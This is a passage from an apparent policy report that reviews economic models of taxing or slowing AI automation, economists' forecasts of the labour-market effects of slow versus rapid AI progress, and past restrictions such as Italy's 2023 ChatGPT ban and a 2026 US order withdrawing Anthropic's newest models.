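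The comparison is closer for countries that export services, because a call centre that loses its American customers to AI may have to close, as the furniture factory did.

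## Models of how fast automation should go

Displaced workers can take decades to find unaffected work, so firms may automate faster than is good for the economy as a whole. Economists have studied this possibility with models in which a government can slow the adoption of automation by taxing it. Several of the models support such a tax, usually a temporary one. The case for slowing the technology's development is much weaker. Lehr and Restrepo compare the two approaches directly and find that slower technological progress would have done more harm than good in both cases they tested.

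### Workers who can't borrow

Suppose AI takes over a bookkeeper's work. She earns less for a few years, then her pay rises again once she has found and learned another job. If she could borrow against her later pay, she could spread the loss over many years. Few banks would lend to her based on a job she doesn't have yet, so she has to cut her spending sharply at first.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2025) argue that firms automate too fast because they ignore this problem. Firms use the market interest rate to compare gains and losses at different dates. Suppose automating a year sooner lowers the bookkeeper's income by $100 this year and raises it by $110 next year. At an interest rate of 5%, a firm would count that as an improvement, since $100 would grow to only $105. But if the bookkeeper were struggling to pay this month's rent, she would rather have the $100 this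 year.

In the model, a government could make displaced workers better off, and nobody else worse off, if it taxed automation and also discouraged some displaced workers from moving into other occupations, where their arrival holds down pay. The argument for slowing automation therefore doesn't depend on wanting to redistribute income. But a tax alone would leave some people worse off.

Beraja and Zorzi also fitted a more detailed model to American wages since 1980. Under the best policy in that model, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level, instead of 16. The tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. The table shows how the policy changes people's welfare, measured as a percentage of their spending, and the dollar equivalent for someone who spends $40,000 a year.

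| Group | Change in welfare | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% | +$320 |
| Other existing workers | -0.19% | -$76 |
| People who start work later | -0.08% | -$32 |
| Overall | +0.20% | +$80 |

The tax closes more than half of the welfare gap that automation creates between the two groups of existing workers. To help displaced workers as much with wage supplements, the government would have to give them an average of about $20,000 each.

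The size of these effects is very uncertain. In a 2022 draft of the same paper, Beraja and Zorzi estimated that the best policy would at least double the time automation takes to reach its halfway point, and that the overall gain would be about 4%. The published gain is a twentieth of that. The best policy slows automation in both versions, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the details of the model, which matters when citing it as a reason to slow AI.

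Beraja and Zorzi expect the problem to be worse with industrial robots and self-checkout than with AI that handles language, because language AI tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. This pattern holds on average, but clerical workers with few savings are also highly exposed to AI. Their model also lets young people choose any occupation when they start work, so it leaves out the fall in hiring of young people found in American payroll records.

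### Islands of work

Lehr and Restrepo arrive at a tax of similar size using a different model. They treat the economy as a set of islands, each representing one kind of work, where everyone initially earns a wage of 1. A new technology then automates the work on some islands, doing one worker's job at a cost of 1/A, where A is the technology's productivity, which rises over time. Employers won't pay a person more than the machine costs after tax, so the wage on an automated island becomes (1 + tax)/A.

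If A is 1.25, for example, the wage falls to 0.80 without a tax and to 0.88 with a tax of 10%. If A is only 1.05, the same tax makes the machine more expensive than a worker, so nobody buys it yet. A modest tax can therefore delay a technology's adoption while it is barely better than people, and reduce the fall in pay once it is adopted.

Workers leave the automated islands gradually, and wages on the other islands rise because automation makes goods cheaper. The tax helps the people who haven't left yet at the expense of everyone else. When there is one automated island, Lehr and Restrepo's formula for the best tax multiplies three numbers:

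- the total pay of workers still on the island, divided by firms' spending on the machines
- how much more an extra dollar is worth to those workers than to the average person
- the percentage by which their wage falls when firms use 1% more machines

Suppose workers on the island earn as much in total as firms spend on machines, a dollar is worth 25% more to them than to the average person, and 1% more machines lowers their wage by 0.4%. The best tax is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%. When workers' total pay falls to a quarter of the spending on machines, the best tax falls to 2.5%. The tax eventually falls to zero because nobody is left on the island to benefit.

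Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to the losses of Americans who held routine jobs in 1985. Their headline result is a tax on automation of 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, which then falls, to 1% by 2020 in the scenario with the quickest phase-out. Their detailed results put the initial tax anywhere from 7% to 16%, depending on whether workers can save, borrow and share risks with each other. Without a tax, automation makes the affected workers 1% to 3% worse off and everyone else 8% better off. The tax improves the affected workers' position by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to turn their loss into a gain, and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points.

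A tax on automation also gives workers less reason to leave a shrinking occupation. When Lehr and Restrepo include this effect in their model, the government phases the tax out sooner and in some cases later subsidises automation to encourage workers to move.

The tax would be unnecessary if the government could identify displaced workers and pay them directly, but that is hard in practice. When Chinese imports displaced American workers, payments from the programme meant for them rose by less than one cent for each dollar of earnings lost. Broader benefits reach more people but also go to many who haven't lost anything. In the routine-work case, the best policy therefore raises income tax rates by only about one percentage point to fund a more generous safety net, and leaves the automation tax almost unchanged. The existing American safety net does make the tax that Lehr and Restrepo recommend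 smaller and shorter-lived.

### Why slower progress is not the same as a tax

A tax on AI and slower progress in AI can raise a worker's pay by the same amount, but slower progress costs everyone else far more. Suppose AI can do a unit of clerical work for $80, so clerks also earn $80 a unit. Clerks do 40 units and AI does 60. A 10% tax raises the cost of AI to $88 a unit, and clerks' pay rises to match. Buyers now want only 95 units, of which clerks still do 40 and AI does 55. Clerks would also earn $88 a unit if there were no tax but AI cost $88 because the technology had advanced more slowly, but then there would be no tax revenue.

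| Who is affected | 10% tax on AI | Slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | +$320 | +$320 |
| Government | +$440 | $0 |
| Buyers | -$780 | -$780 |
| Total | -$20 | -$460 |

With the tax, most of what buyers lose goes to clerks or to the government, which can give it back. The only waste comes from the five units that buyers no longer buy, even though they were worth more than they cost to produce. With slower progress, the extra $8 for each unit that AI produces pays for computing and other resources that a better technology would have saved.

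If the government returns the tax revenue to buyers, the tax is worthwhile when a dollar matters more than about 1.06 times as much to a clerk as to a buyer. For slower progress to be worthwhile, a dollar would have to matter more than 2.4 times as much. The loss from the tax also shrinks faster than the tax itself. Halving the tax would cut the total loss from $20 to $5, while halving the increase in AI's cost would cut the loss from slower progress only from $460 to $235.

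Lehr and Restrepo tested the effect of technology advancing 50% more slowly to the same final level. Even with no tax, welfare would have been 0.42% lower in the case of routine work and 0.05% lower in the case of Chinese imports. They also proved that once a government has set the best tax, faster progress always raises welfare, because the government could reproduce the slower path by taxing the technology more and would also collect the revenue.

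The result could be different for AI. Lehr and Restrepo's model implies that slowing AI would have the best chance of helping if displaced workers had few savings and lost so much that their spending fell far behind other people's, if they had trouble moving, and if AI improved abruptly at the start. Under the opposite conditions, faster progress is most likely to help, even without a tax. Slow movement alone is not enough for slower progress to help, because workers in the routine case moved very slowly and slower progress still did harm.

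AI could meet the condition about abrupt progress better than earlier automation did, because models improve within months. Slower progress is also less wasteful while people still do most of the work. If clerks in the example did 80 of the original 100 units, slower progress would give them $640 and cost buyers $780, so it would be worthwhile if a dollar mattered at least about 1.2 times as much to a clerk as to a buyer. But that assumes AI already determines what clerks earn. American base pay has so far changed little with AI exposure, so a slowdown now may prevent few pay cuts.

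A government that can't tax adoption has a stronger reason to consider slowing development. Taxing the right uses of AI is difficult, since the same subscription may help one employee write reports and replace another. Slowing development doesn't require telling these uses apart, but it delays both. Lehr and Restrepo's model covers only technologies that replace workers, so it leaves out what people would lose if a slowdown also delayed tools that make them more productive.

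### How much time a delay gives workers

The table below shows the share of workers who would move during a delay. Lehr and Restrepo don't report these shares, which are calculated here from yearly reallocation rates. At a yearly rate of r, the share of workers who have moved after t years is 1 - e^(-rt). The first column of shares uses Lehr and Restrepo's rate for routine work, 2.7% a year. The second adds the 2% a year they allow for retiring workers whose successors start in other occupations. The last uses 20% a year, roughly how quickly workers would have had to move for the model to justify Colombia's abrupt tariff cuts in 1990.

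| Length of delay | Moved at 2.7% a year | Moved or retired at 4.7% a year | Moved at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 9% | 33% |
| 5 years | 13% | 21% | 63% |
| 10 years | 24% | 37% | 86% |
| 20 years | 42% | 61% | 98% |
| Time for half to move | 26 years | 15 years | 3.5 years |

A two-year delay would therefore give only about one affected worker in 20 time to move. Two years is a very long time for AI developers, because the time horizons that METR measures would lengthen about a hundredfold in that period if they kept growing at their recent rate.

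Even 5% may be too high, because people in the model leave an island when its wage falls, and they have less reason to leave while a delay protects their pay. A delay helps workers more if they know what will follow it. When workers in Lehr and Restrepo's model can save, the best tax keeps automation out for about five years so that they can prepare. Someone who saved 5% of their pay over those five years would have a quarter of a year's pay, enough to cover a 10% pay cut for two and a half years.

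These calculations assume that each worker's chance of moving doesn't depend on how many others are looking for work. *Too fast to adjust*, by Eduardo Levy Yeyati, drops that assumption. In its model, displaced workers queue for retraining, and some give up and never return to work. The speed of adoption, κ, doesn't change the share of jobs that AI eventually takes, but it does raise the peak share displaced in a single year, which equals the eventual share multiplied by κ/4. If AI eventually takes 20% of jobs, the peak is 1% of jobs a year when κ is 0.2 and 2% when κ is 0.4. Faster adoption makes the queues longer, so more people give up and leave the workforce permanently.

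Firms in this model adopt AI too quickly because each ignores how its layoffs lengthen the queue for everyone else. Slower adoption would be better, but the best speed rises if the government expands retraining, because more people can then move before they give up. Levy Yeyati concludes that governments should invest in retraining and then let adoption speed up. He assumes rather than measures how strongly long queues discourage people, and Lehr and Restrepo's historical estimates don't clearly support that assumption.

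### Firms that lay off each other's customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competing firms automate so much that they damage their own profits. Workers are also customers, so when a firm lays people off, some of the lost spending would have gone to its competitors. The firm keeps everything it saves on wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

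Suppose ten identical firms pay a wage of 1 for each task, and AI can do the task for 0.3, so automating it saves 0.7. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, so they lose 0.7 per task. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry 0.35 in sales. The firm that automates the task bears a tenth of this loss, or 0.035.

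Some tasks are also harder to automate than others. In the model, the extra cost of automating one more task equals k times the share of tasks a firm has already automated. With k = 1, each firm keeps automating until that share reaches 0.7 - 0.035, or 66.5%. If the ten firms coordinated, they would count the full loss of 0.35 and stop at 35%. A tax of 0.315 per task, equal to the loss each firm imposes on the other nine, would bring them down to 35% without an agreement.

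The problem grows with the number of firms. The table applies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formulas to industries of different sizes. Profits are per task a firm originally had, compared with no automation and before any tax.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Change in workers' income | Change in profit per task | Tax that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | -25% | +0.061 | 0 |
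| 2 | 52.5% | -37% | +0.046 | 0.175 |
| 10 | 66.5% | -47% | +0.012 | 0.315 |
| 100 | 69.7% | -49% | +0.001 | 0.347 |

A promise to hold back wouldn't stop firms from automating too much, because each firm earns more by automating regardless of what the others do. A universal basic income or a tax on profits could help people who lose their jobs, but wouldn't change how much firms automate. Retraining and wage insurance would reduce the excess automation because they replace more of the lost income. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs than before, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation.

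The tax in this example is 0.315 on a task that costs 0.3 to do with AI, a rate of 105%, compared with Lehr and Restrepo's 7.5% to 10%. A rate this high makes it important to check the assumptions behind it, particularly those about demand.

In the basic model, each task produces the same amount whether a person or AI does it, so the industry's output doesn't fall when firms lay people off. Weaker demand only lowers the price, so firms lose revenue but their customers get the same products for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure incomes and profits in money, without adjusting for lower prices, and acknowledge that this understates what people gain when AI is more productive. The 35% benchmark also maximises the firms' joint profits. Competition authorities would normally worry about a group of firms that agreed to keep prices high by not cutting costs.

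The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, the same share that workers spend, the ten firms would still automate 63.6% of tasks. If they spent 90%, the firms would automate 51.6%. The assumption is roughly right in direction, since rich households spend much less of each extra dollar than others do. Falling wages would also narrow the gap. At a wage of 0.8, the firms would automate 47% of tasks if they acted alone and 22% if they coordinated, but workers would have taken a 20% pay cut.

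A more serious limitation is that the model contains only one industry. It treats money that owners, AI suppliers or the remaining workers spend elsewhere as lost, even though that money pays for other firms' products and other people's wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that including more industries would make the problem worse, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all of them. That is true of the lost wages, but the money that firms no longer pay in wages also goes to someone. The overall effect depends on two things the model leaves out: how much of that money people save instead of spending, and whether investment or lower interest rates make up the difference.

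If this mechanism were already strong, profits would be falling in competitive industries while firms laid off large numbers of people. But American profits reached a record share of GDP in 2026, and there had been no mass displacement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly, and they describe it as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. They also warn that a tax in a single country could push automation abroad. The model is a reason to watch how much income displaced workers recover, but not a good basis for setting a tax rate.

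### Taxes to reduce inequality

Two earlier papers justify automation taxes as a way to redistribute income. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) assumes that existing workers cannot change occupations, while young people can choose new ones. Lehr and Restrepo explain that the best tax in this model is positive during the transition and falls to zero when the affected generations retire. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) studies lasting inequality between workers with different abilities. In their model, a technology that lowers low earners' pay relative to high earners' pay may justify a permanent tax, because an income tax alone redistributes less effectively.

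Both models require society to give up some output in return for more equality. Beraja and Zorzi avoid this trade-off because automation in their model is inefficiently fast to begin with. Their result depends on workers changing jobs slowly and being unable to borrow freely in the meantime, and they point out that neither of the other models combines these two features. Workers in Costinot and Werning's model change jobs instantly, so they have no temporary loss to cover by borrowing, and workers in Guerreiro and colleagues' model can borrow freely.

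Whether AI should be taxed may also depend on whose pay it lowers. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) divide workers into cognitive and manual types. The government can see what people earn but not which type they are, so cognitive workers might choose to earn less to receive support meant for manual workers. AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay, which weakens this incentive, so in their model the government should subsidise AI at first.

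Growiec and colleagues conclude that the government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider moving to manual jobs. Their formal result, however, applies when manual workers are tempted to pass themselves off as cognitive ones, which would make most sense if AI had pushed cognitive pay so low that the government was supporting cognitive workers. Both conditions depend on relative pay, which AI has not clearly changed so far. The model also assumes that workers can't change between cognitive and manual types and that there is no unemployment, so it can't determine how fast AI should spread.

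### When the costs fall on later generations

A temporary slowdown is most useful if the harm from automation is temporary. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) describes a harm that grows over time. In their model, people can do senior work only if they have done junior work first. When AI takes over junior tasks, junior pay falls and senior pay rises, so people have to wait longer for the rewards of an experience-based career.

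Suppose juniors earn $40,000 and seniors earn $60,000, and AI then does junior work for 5% less. If senior work accounts for 60% of the value of output, junior pay in the model falls to $38,000 and senior pay rises to about $62,100. For a young person who values a dollar of later pay at 50 cents today, the value of the whole career falls from $70,000 to about $69,000. Some people choose other work, and the country eventually has fewer experienced workers. If AI instead did junior work for a quarter of the old cost, senior pay would rise to about $151,000 and the career would become more attractive than before.

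Automation that barely saves money can therefore lower a country's output in the long run. But Asriyan and colleagues show that a government can't prevent this without hurting someone. People who are already senior gain most, because they receive the higher senior pay and never had to accept the lower junior pay. A temporary tax would only postpone the problem, because the early years look good and later generations are worse off, unlike in Beraja and Zorzi's model, where the losses come during the transition and the economy recovers.

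Asriyan and colleagues find some support for the model in data on American robots. In industries where robots mostly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce aged and the pay gap between younger and older workers widened. They also estimate that robots raised total output, but that people leaving the labour force cancelled out almost all of the growth in GDP. Whether AI will have the same effect depends on how much it saves employers and whether firms find other ways to train people.

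### Which kind of slowdown the models support

The models differ on why a government should intervene and for how long, but in most of those that support slowing automation, the government slows adoption.

| Model | Reason to intervene | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | Temporary adoption slowdown |
| Lehr and Restrepo | Displaced workers lose while others gain | Temporary adoption slowdown, but no development slowdown in the cases tested |
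| *Too fast to adjust* | Long queues for retraining push people out of work for good | Slower adoption, unless retraining expands |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Layoffs reduce competitors' sales | Adoption slowdown for as long as displaced workers' income isn't replaced |
| Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles | Existing workers are stuck in their occupations | Adoption slowdown until they retire |
| Costinot and Werning | Automation causes lasting inequality | Permanent tax on adoption |
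| Growiec and colleagues | Redistribution between cognitive and manual workers | Neither slowdown at first; a tax on AI if relative pay changes enough |
| Asriyan and colleagues | Later generations lose | Neither, since every remedy hurts some workers |

Governments could also influence which technologies companies develop, rather than how fast. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering innovation towards technologies that complement workers is most valuable where safety nets work badly. As technology makes labour less valuable, steering helps more at first, but beyond a certain point it helps less and the government should rely more on redistribution. Steering would slow some kinds of AI development and speed up others.

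The models that recommend a temporary tax also assume that displaced workers will eventually have better work to move to. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, pay on the unaffected islands rises throughout, and firms can obtain capital at a fixed interest rate. These assumptions rule out the danger, raised by Korinek and Suh, that automation could grow faster than the supply of capital and lower wages almost everywhere. If AI could do most kinds of work within a few years, there might be few unaffected islands left, and estimates based on clerks and factory workers who could still move to other work would be a poor guide to how fast AI should spread.

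## Forecasts for slow and fast AI progress

In the most detailed survey of economists' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, respondents expect rapid progress to leave about 11 million fewer Americans in the labour force by 2050 than slow progress would, in an economy about 40% larger. These forecasts show what workers might gain and lose from faster AI, but they don't measure what a slowdown would achieve.

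### The survey and its scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents spent about eight hours each on forecasts for the American economy. They said what they expected, and what they would expect if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid.

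The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, not how widely employers use it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to each scenario.

| Scenario | Software work AI can do | Robots | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | About half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
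| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Do the same in any American home, as fast as people | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Anything a freelance engineer can do, at least as well | Do housework and basic plumbing in any home in the world | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. This weighting lowers the median forecast of the participation rate in 2050 under rapid progress from 58% to 55%.

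### Fewer workers and more output

The table shows economists' median forecasts for 2050. The growth rates are yearly averages over the preceding five years, and income is adjusted for inflation.

| Measure | Latest figure in the survey (2023 to 2025) | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
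| Growth in GDP | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income | $80,600 | $91,900 | $95,100 | $100,000 |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Labor force participation is 4.2 percentage points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress. Among about 270 million American adults, that is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. Unemployment is also one percentage point higher, so about 12 million fewer people would have jobs.

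Some of these people might stop working because AI had made them rich enough, but the economists put more emphasis on workers who give up looking for jobs because their skills are obsolete. The economists also expect participation to fall under slow progress, mainly because the population is ageing. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects a participation rate of about 62% in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists may therefore expect AI to push some people out of work even if it improves slowly, or they may be more pessimistic about ageing than the CBO.

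Under rapid progress, labour force participation could fall much further than the median forecast. The typical economist's 80% range for 2050 runs from 45.5% to 61%. Combining all the economists' answers, Karger and colleagues find about a 14% chance of a rate below 45%, which would mean at least 38 million fewer people in the labour force than in the median forecast for slow progress. Since economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, the probability of both is about 2%. Someone could reasonably support a slowdown as insurance against this outcome, and the case is stronger if rapid progress is more likely than the economists thought.

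Output would be lower under slow progress than under rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that GDP would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 under rapid progress. At the 2% growth that economists expect under slow progress, it would be about $39 trillion. AI experts expect a larger difference, with growth of 5.3% a year by 2050 under rapid progress and 2.6% under slow progress.

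Economists who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree widely about how it will affect work. Differences between scenarios account for only about 4% of the variation in their forecasts of labor force participation in 2050. About 40% comes from economists disagreeing about what would happen at the same speed of progress, and the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The 4% is small partly because the economists thought rapid progress unlikely. They may also have interpreted the same scenario differently, since each scenario combines office work with robotics.

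### Who would receive the extra output

Workers as a group would earn more under rapid progress, even with a smaller share of output. If output in 2050 is 100 under slow progress, workers' 52% share is 52. Under rapid progress, output is about 141 and their 45% share is about 63, or 22% more. Owners of capital get 61% more. This calculation is rough because the forecasts of workers' share cover only nonfarm businesses. That share had fallen to 53.0% by the third quarter of 2026, below what economists expected for 2030 under moderate progress, although tariffs may explain much of the fall.

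The typical household gains less from rapid progress than workers' total pay would suggest, with an income only 9% higher than under slow progress. Economists also disagree about whether it would gain at all. A quarter of their forecasts for rapid progress put median household income in 2050 at $81,200 or less, almost the same as in 2023. The equivalent figure for slow progress is $88,500.

Wealth would become much more concentrated under rapid progress, with the richest tenth of American households holding 80% of the country's wealth in 2050, a share they last held in 1939. Under slow progress, they would hold 73.1%. If total wealth grew in line with output, the richest tenth would be 54% richer under rapid progress than under slow progress, and the other nine-tenths about 5% richer. Superforecasters expect less concentration, with the richest tenth holding 75% under rapid progress. Many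 respondents thought the outcome would depend on whether governments taxed and redistributed the gains.

### What respondents expected of policies

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. The table shows the effects that economists expected by 2030 if AI progress is rapid, and how many respondents supported each policy.

| Policy | Effect on participation | Effect on yearly GDP growth | Support among economists | Support among the public |
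|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +1 point | +0.2 points | 72% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62% | 64% |
| Federal programme to speed up AI | 0 | +0.2 points | 56% | 45% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | -2 points | 0 | 37% | 48% |
| Tax on electricity used for AI | 0 | 0 | 31% | 55% |
| Guaranteed government job | +2 points | 0 | 14% | 57% |

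Participation in 2030 is forecast to be 2.2 points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, so retraining would close almost half of that gap without reducing growth. But some economists doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI improved, and workers' past experience gives little reason to expect retraining to work that well.

The electricity tax comes closest of the six to a slowdown. It would charge large AI operators $50 per megawatt-hour, adding a little over a third to the average price of electricity. Economists expected no effect on participation, and some thought companies would avoid the tax or barely notice it. A cap on computing power or a halt to training could have much larger effects, but the survey didn't cover either.

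### Why slow progress is not the same as a slowdown

Respondents imagined a world in which AI can do less by 2030, whatever the reason. Progress may stay slow for decades if the technology proves hard to improve, but if a law holds AI back, the technology remains just as feasible, and developers can catch up when the law ends or continue in another country. Karger and colleagues also caution that worlds with slow and rapid progress would probably differ in ways other than AI's abilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

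Economists' forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would lower labor force participation by 2.2 percentage points in 2030 and 4.2 points in 2050, compared with slow progress. If this difference grows steadily, it increases by 0.1 points a year, so a law that delayed the rapid scenario by five years and changed nothing else would reduce the 2050 difference by only half a point.

| Course of AI progress | Participation in 2050 | Output in 2050 (rapid = 100) |
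|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 55.0% | 100 |
| Rapid, but five years late | 55.5% | 93 |
| Slow | 59.2% | 71 |

The delay would keep about 1.4 million more people in the labour force in 2050, not 11 million. The effect would be larger in 2030, at about 6 million people, and some of them could retire before the change arrived. The calculation leaves out any benefit from governments and workers using the time to prepare, and the danger that the change would be more abrupt once the law ended.

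Because the scenarios concern what AI can do, they are more relevant to a development slowdown than to an adoption slowdown.

### How far AI had advanced by late 2026

AI has already passed parts of the slow scenario, four years early. In that scenario, AI can complete half of freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours. The best public models can now complete half of METR's checkable tasks that would take a person 27 hours. The scenario also assumes that AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. But OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem open since 1991.

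The moderate scenario is harder to reach because it requires AI to complete almost all five-day software jobs, not half of them. Requiring a higher success rate can greatly shorten the tasks AI can handle. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, it expected AI to handle only tasks that take a person hours or days. Robots are also closer to the slow scenario. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts with 96% success, but that is much easier than doing housework in any home.

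A slowdown that began now could not return office work to the slow scenario unless governments withdrew existing models, so it is more realistic to compare moderate with rapid progress. Under moderate progress, labor force participation in 2050 is 2 percentage points (about 5 million people) higher than under rapid progress, and output is about 16% lower. Both the gain in employment and the loss of output are roughly half as large as when slow progress is compared with rapid progress.

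### Newer forecasts

In February 2026, the median economist in a shorter version of the survey gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts and economists, ran the shorter version, and Karger and colleagues compare its results with their own. The two groups differ, so the higher figure doesn't prove that economists changed their minds. The groups' forecasts for work were almost the same, with participation in 2050 at 60% under slow progress and 55% under rapid progress. Both surveys came before most of AI's progress in 2026.

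Specialists in forecasting AI have changed their expectations more. The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts when a leading AI developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

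A much larger change came in November. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one developer's research.

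If they are right, economists greatly underestimated the chance of rapid progress by 2030. If that chance is 50% instead of 14%, the economists' answers imply about a 7% chance that labor force participation will be below 45% in 2050. But the AI Futures Project forecasts what AI will be able to do, not how many people will have jobs. AI could also replace the best researchers while robots still struggle with housework. The rapid scenario and the economists' forecasts for it would then not quite apply.

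## Cases in which a technology was held back

Governments and unions have held back AI and other technologies, nearly always by restricting their use. Two interruptions to AI each lasted less than a month, so researchers could study programmers' output but learn little about jobs or pay. Restrictions meant to protect workers have lasted longer, but most are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects. The clearest evidence that a restriction can preserve jobs comes from petrol stations.

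### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. The ban was not meant to protect jobs, but because it came without warning, researchers could compare Italians who had lost ChatGPT with people in nearby countries who still had it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before Italy banned ChatGPT and four after. Italians' overall output did not change significantly, although the share who resolved a reported problem on a given day fell by about a third, from a low base. Less experienced programmers became more productive. In the first two working days of the ban, they were about 10% more likely to contribute anything, and project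 owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been giving novices wrong answers that they couldn't recognise, or distracting them.

A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached a different conclusion after comparing 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, including the whole of the ban. Italians' output fell by 6.4%, a little more than one day's work for a typical programmer over the four weeks of the ban. Their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Novices' output had benefited most from ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

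Both results could be right. The novices' burst of activity was already fading by the third day, and someone can work faster without help for a few days but still get less done over a month. The 16-week study is the better guide to what a lasting ban would do. Neither study provides much evidence about novices today, because AI models make far fewer programming mistakes than they did in 2023.

An earlier paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), estimated much greater damage. Italian programmers who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely to release finished software in the first two business days of the ban, then recovered. But releases are rare, with only about 2.4% of these users making one on a given day, and their total activity did not change significantly. The 2024 paper supersedes this one and uses a larger sample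 and broader measures of output.

Some Italians got round the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, Claude or Google's Bard, which the ban did not cover. But many companies forbid such workarounds on their own networks, and the ban seems to have reduced AI use in offices. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian financial analysts relied on AI less during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms.

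An earlier version of that research, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues' *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), found that the shares of Italian firms with high exposure to ChatGPT did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms, after allowing for the performance of similar firms elsewhere in Europe. Smaller and newer firms lost the most. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly, perhaps because the ban protected large companies from small rivals that were using ChatGPT to catch up.

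Four weeks of lost work can't explain a 9% fall. A company worth 15 times its annual profit should lose only about 0.5% of its value if it makes no profit for four weeks. Investors probably feared that Italy would go on restricting AI, which would also explain why the shares of exposed firms had not recovered two months after the ban ended. A temporary restriction can therefore be costly if nobody knows whether it will return.

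### The withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models

In June 2026 the US government took away the newest AI models but left older ones in place, which is closer to what a development slowdown would do. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5, released three days earlier, and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company could not reliably check users' nationality. Graylin and Rosenwasser, on the website Lawfare, describe the order as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one.

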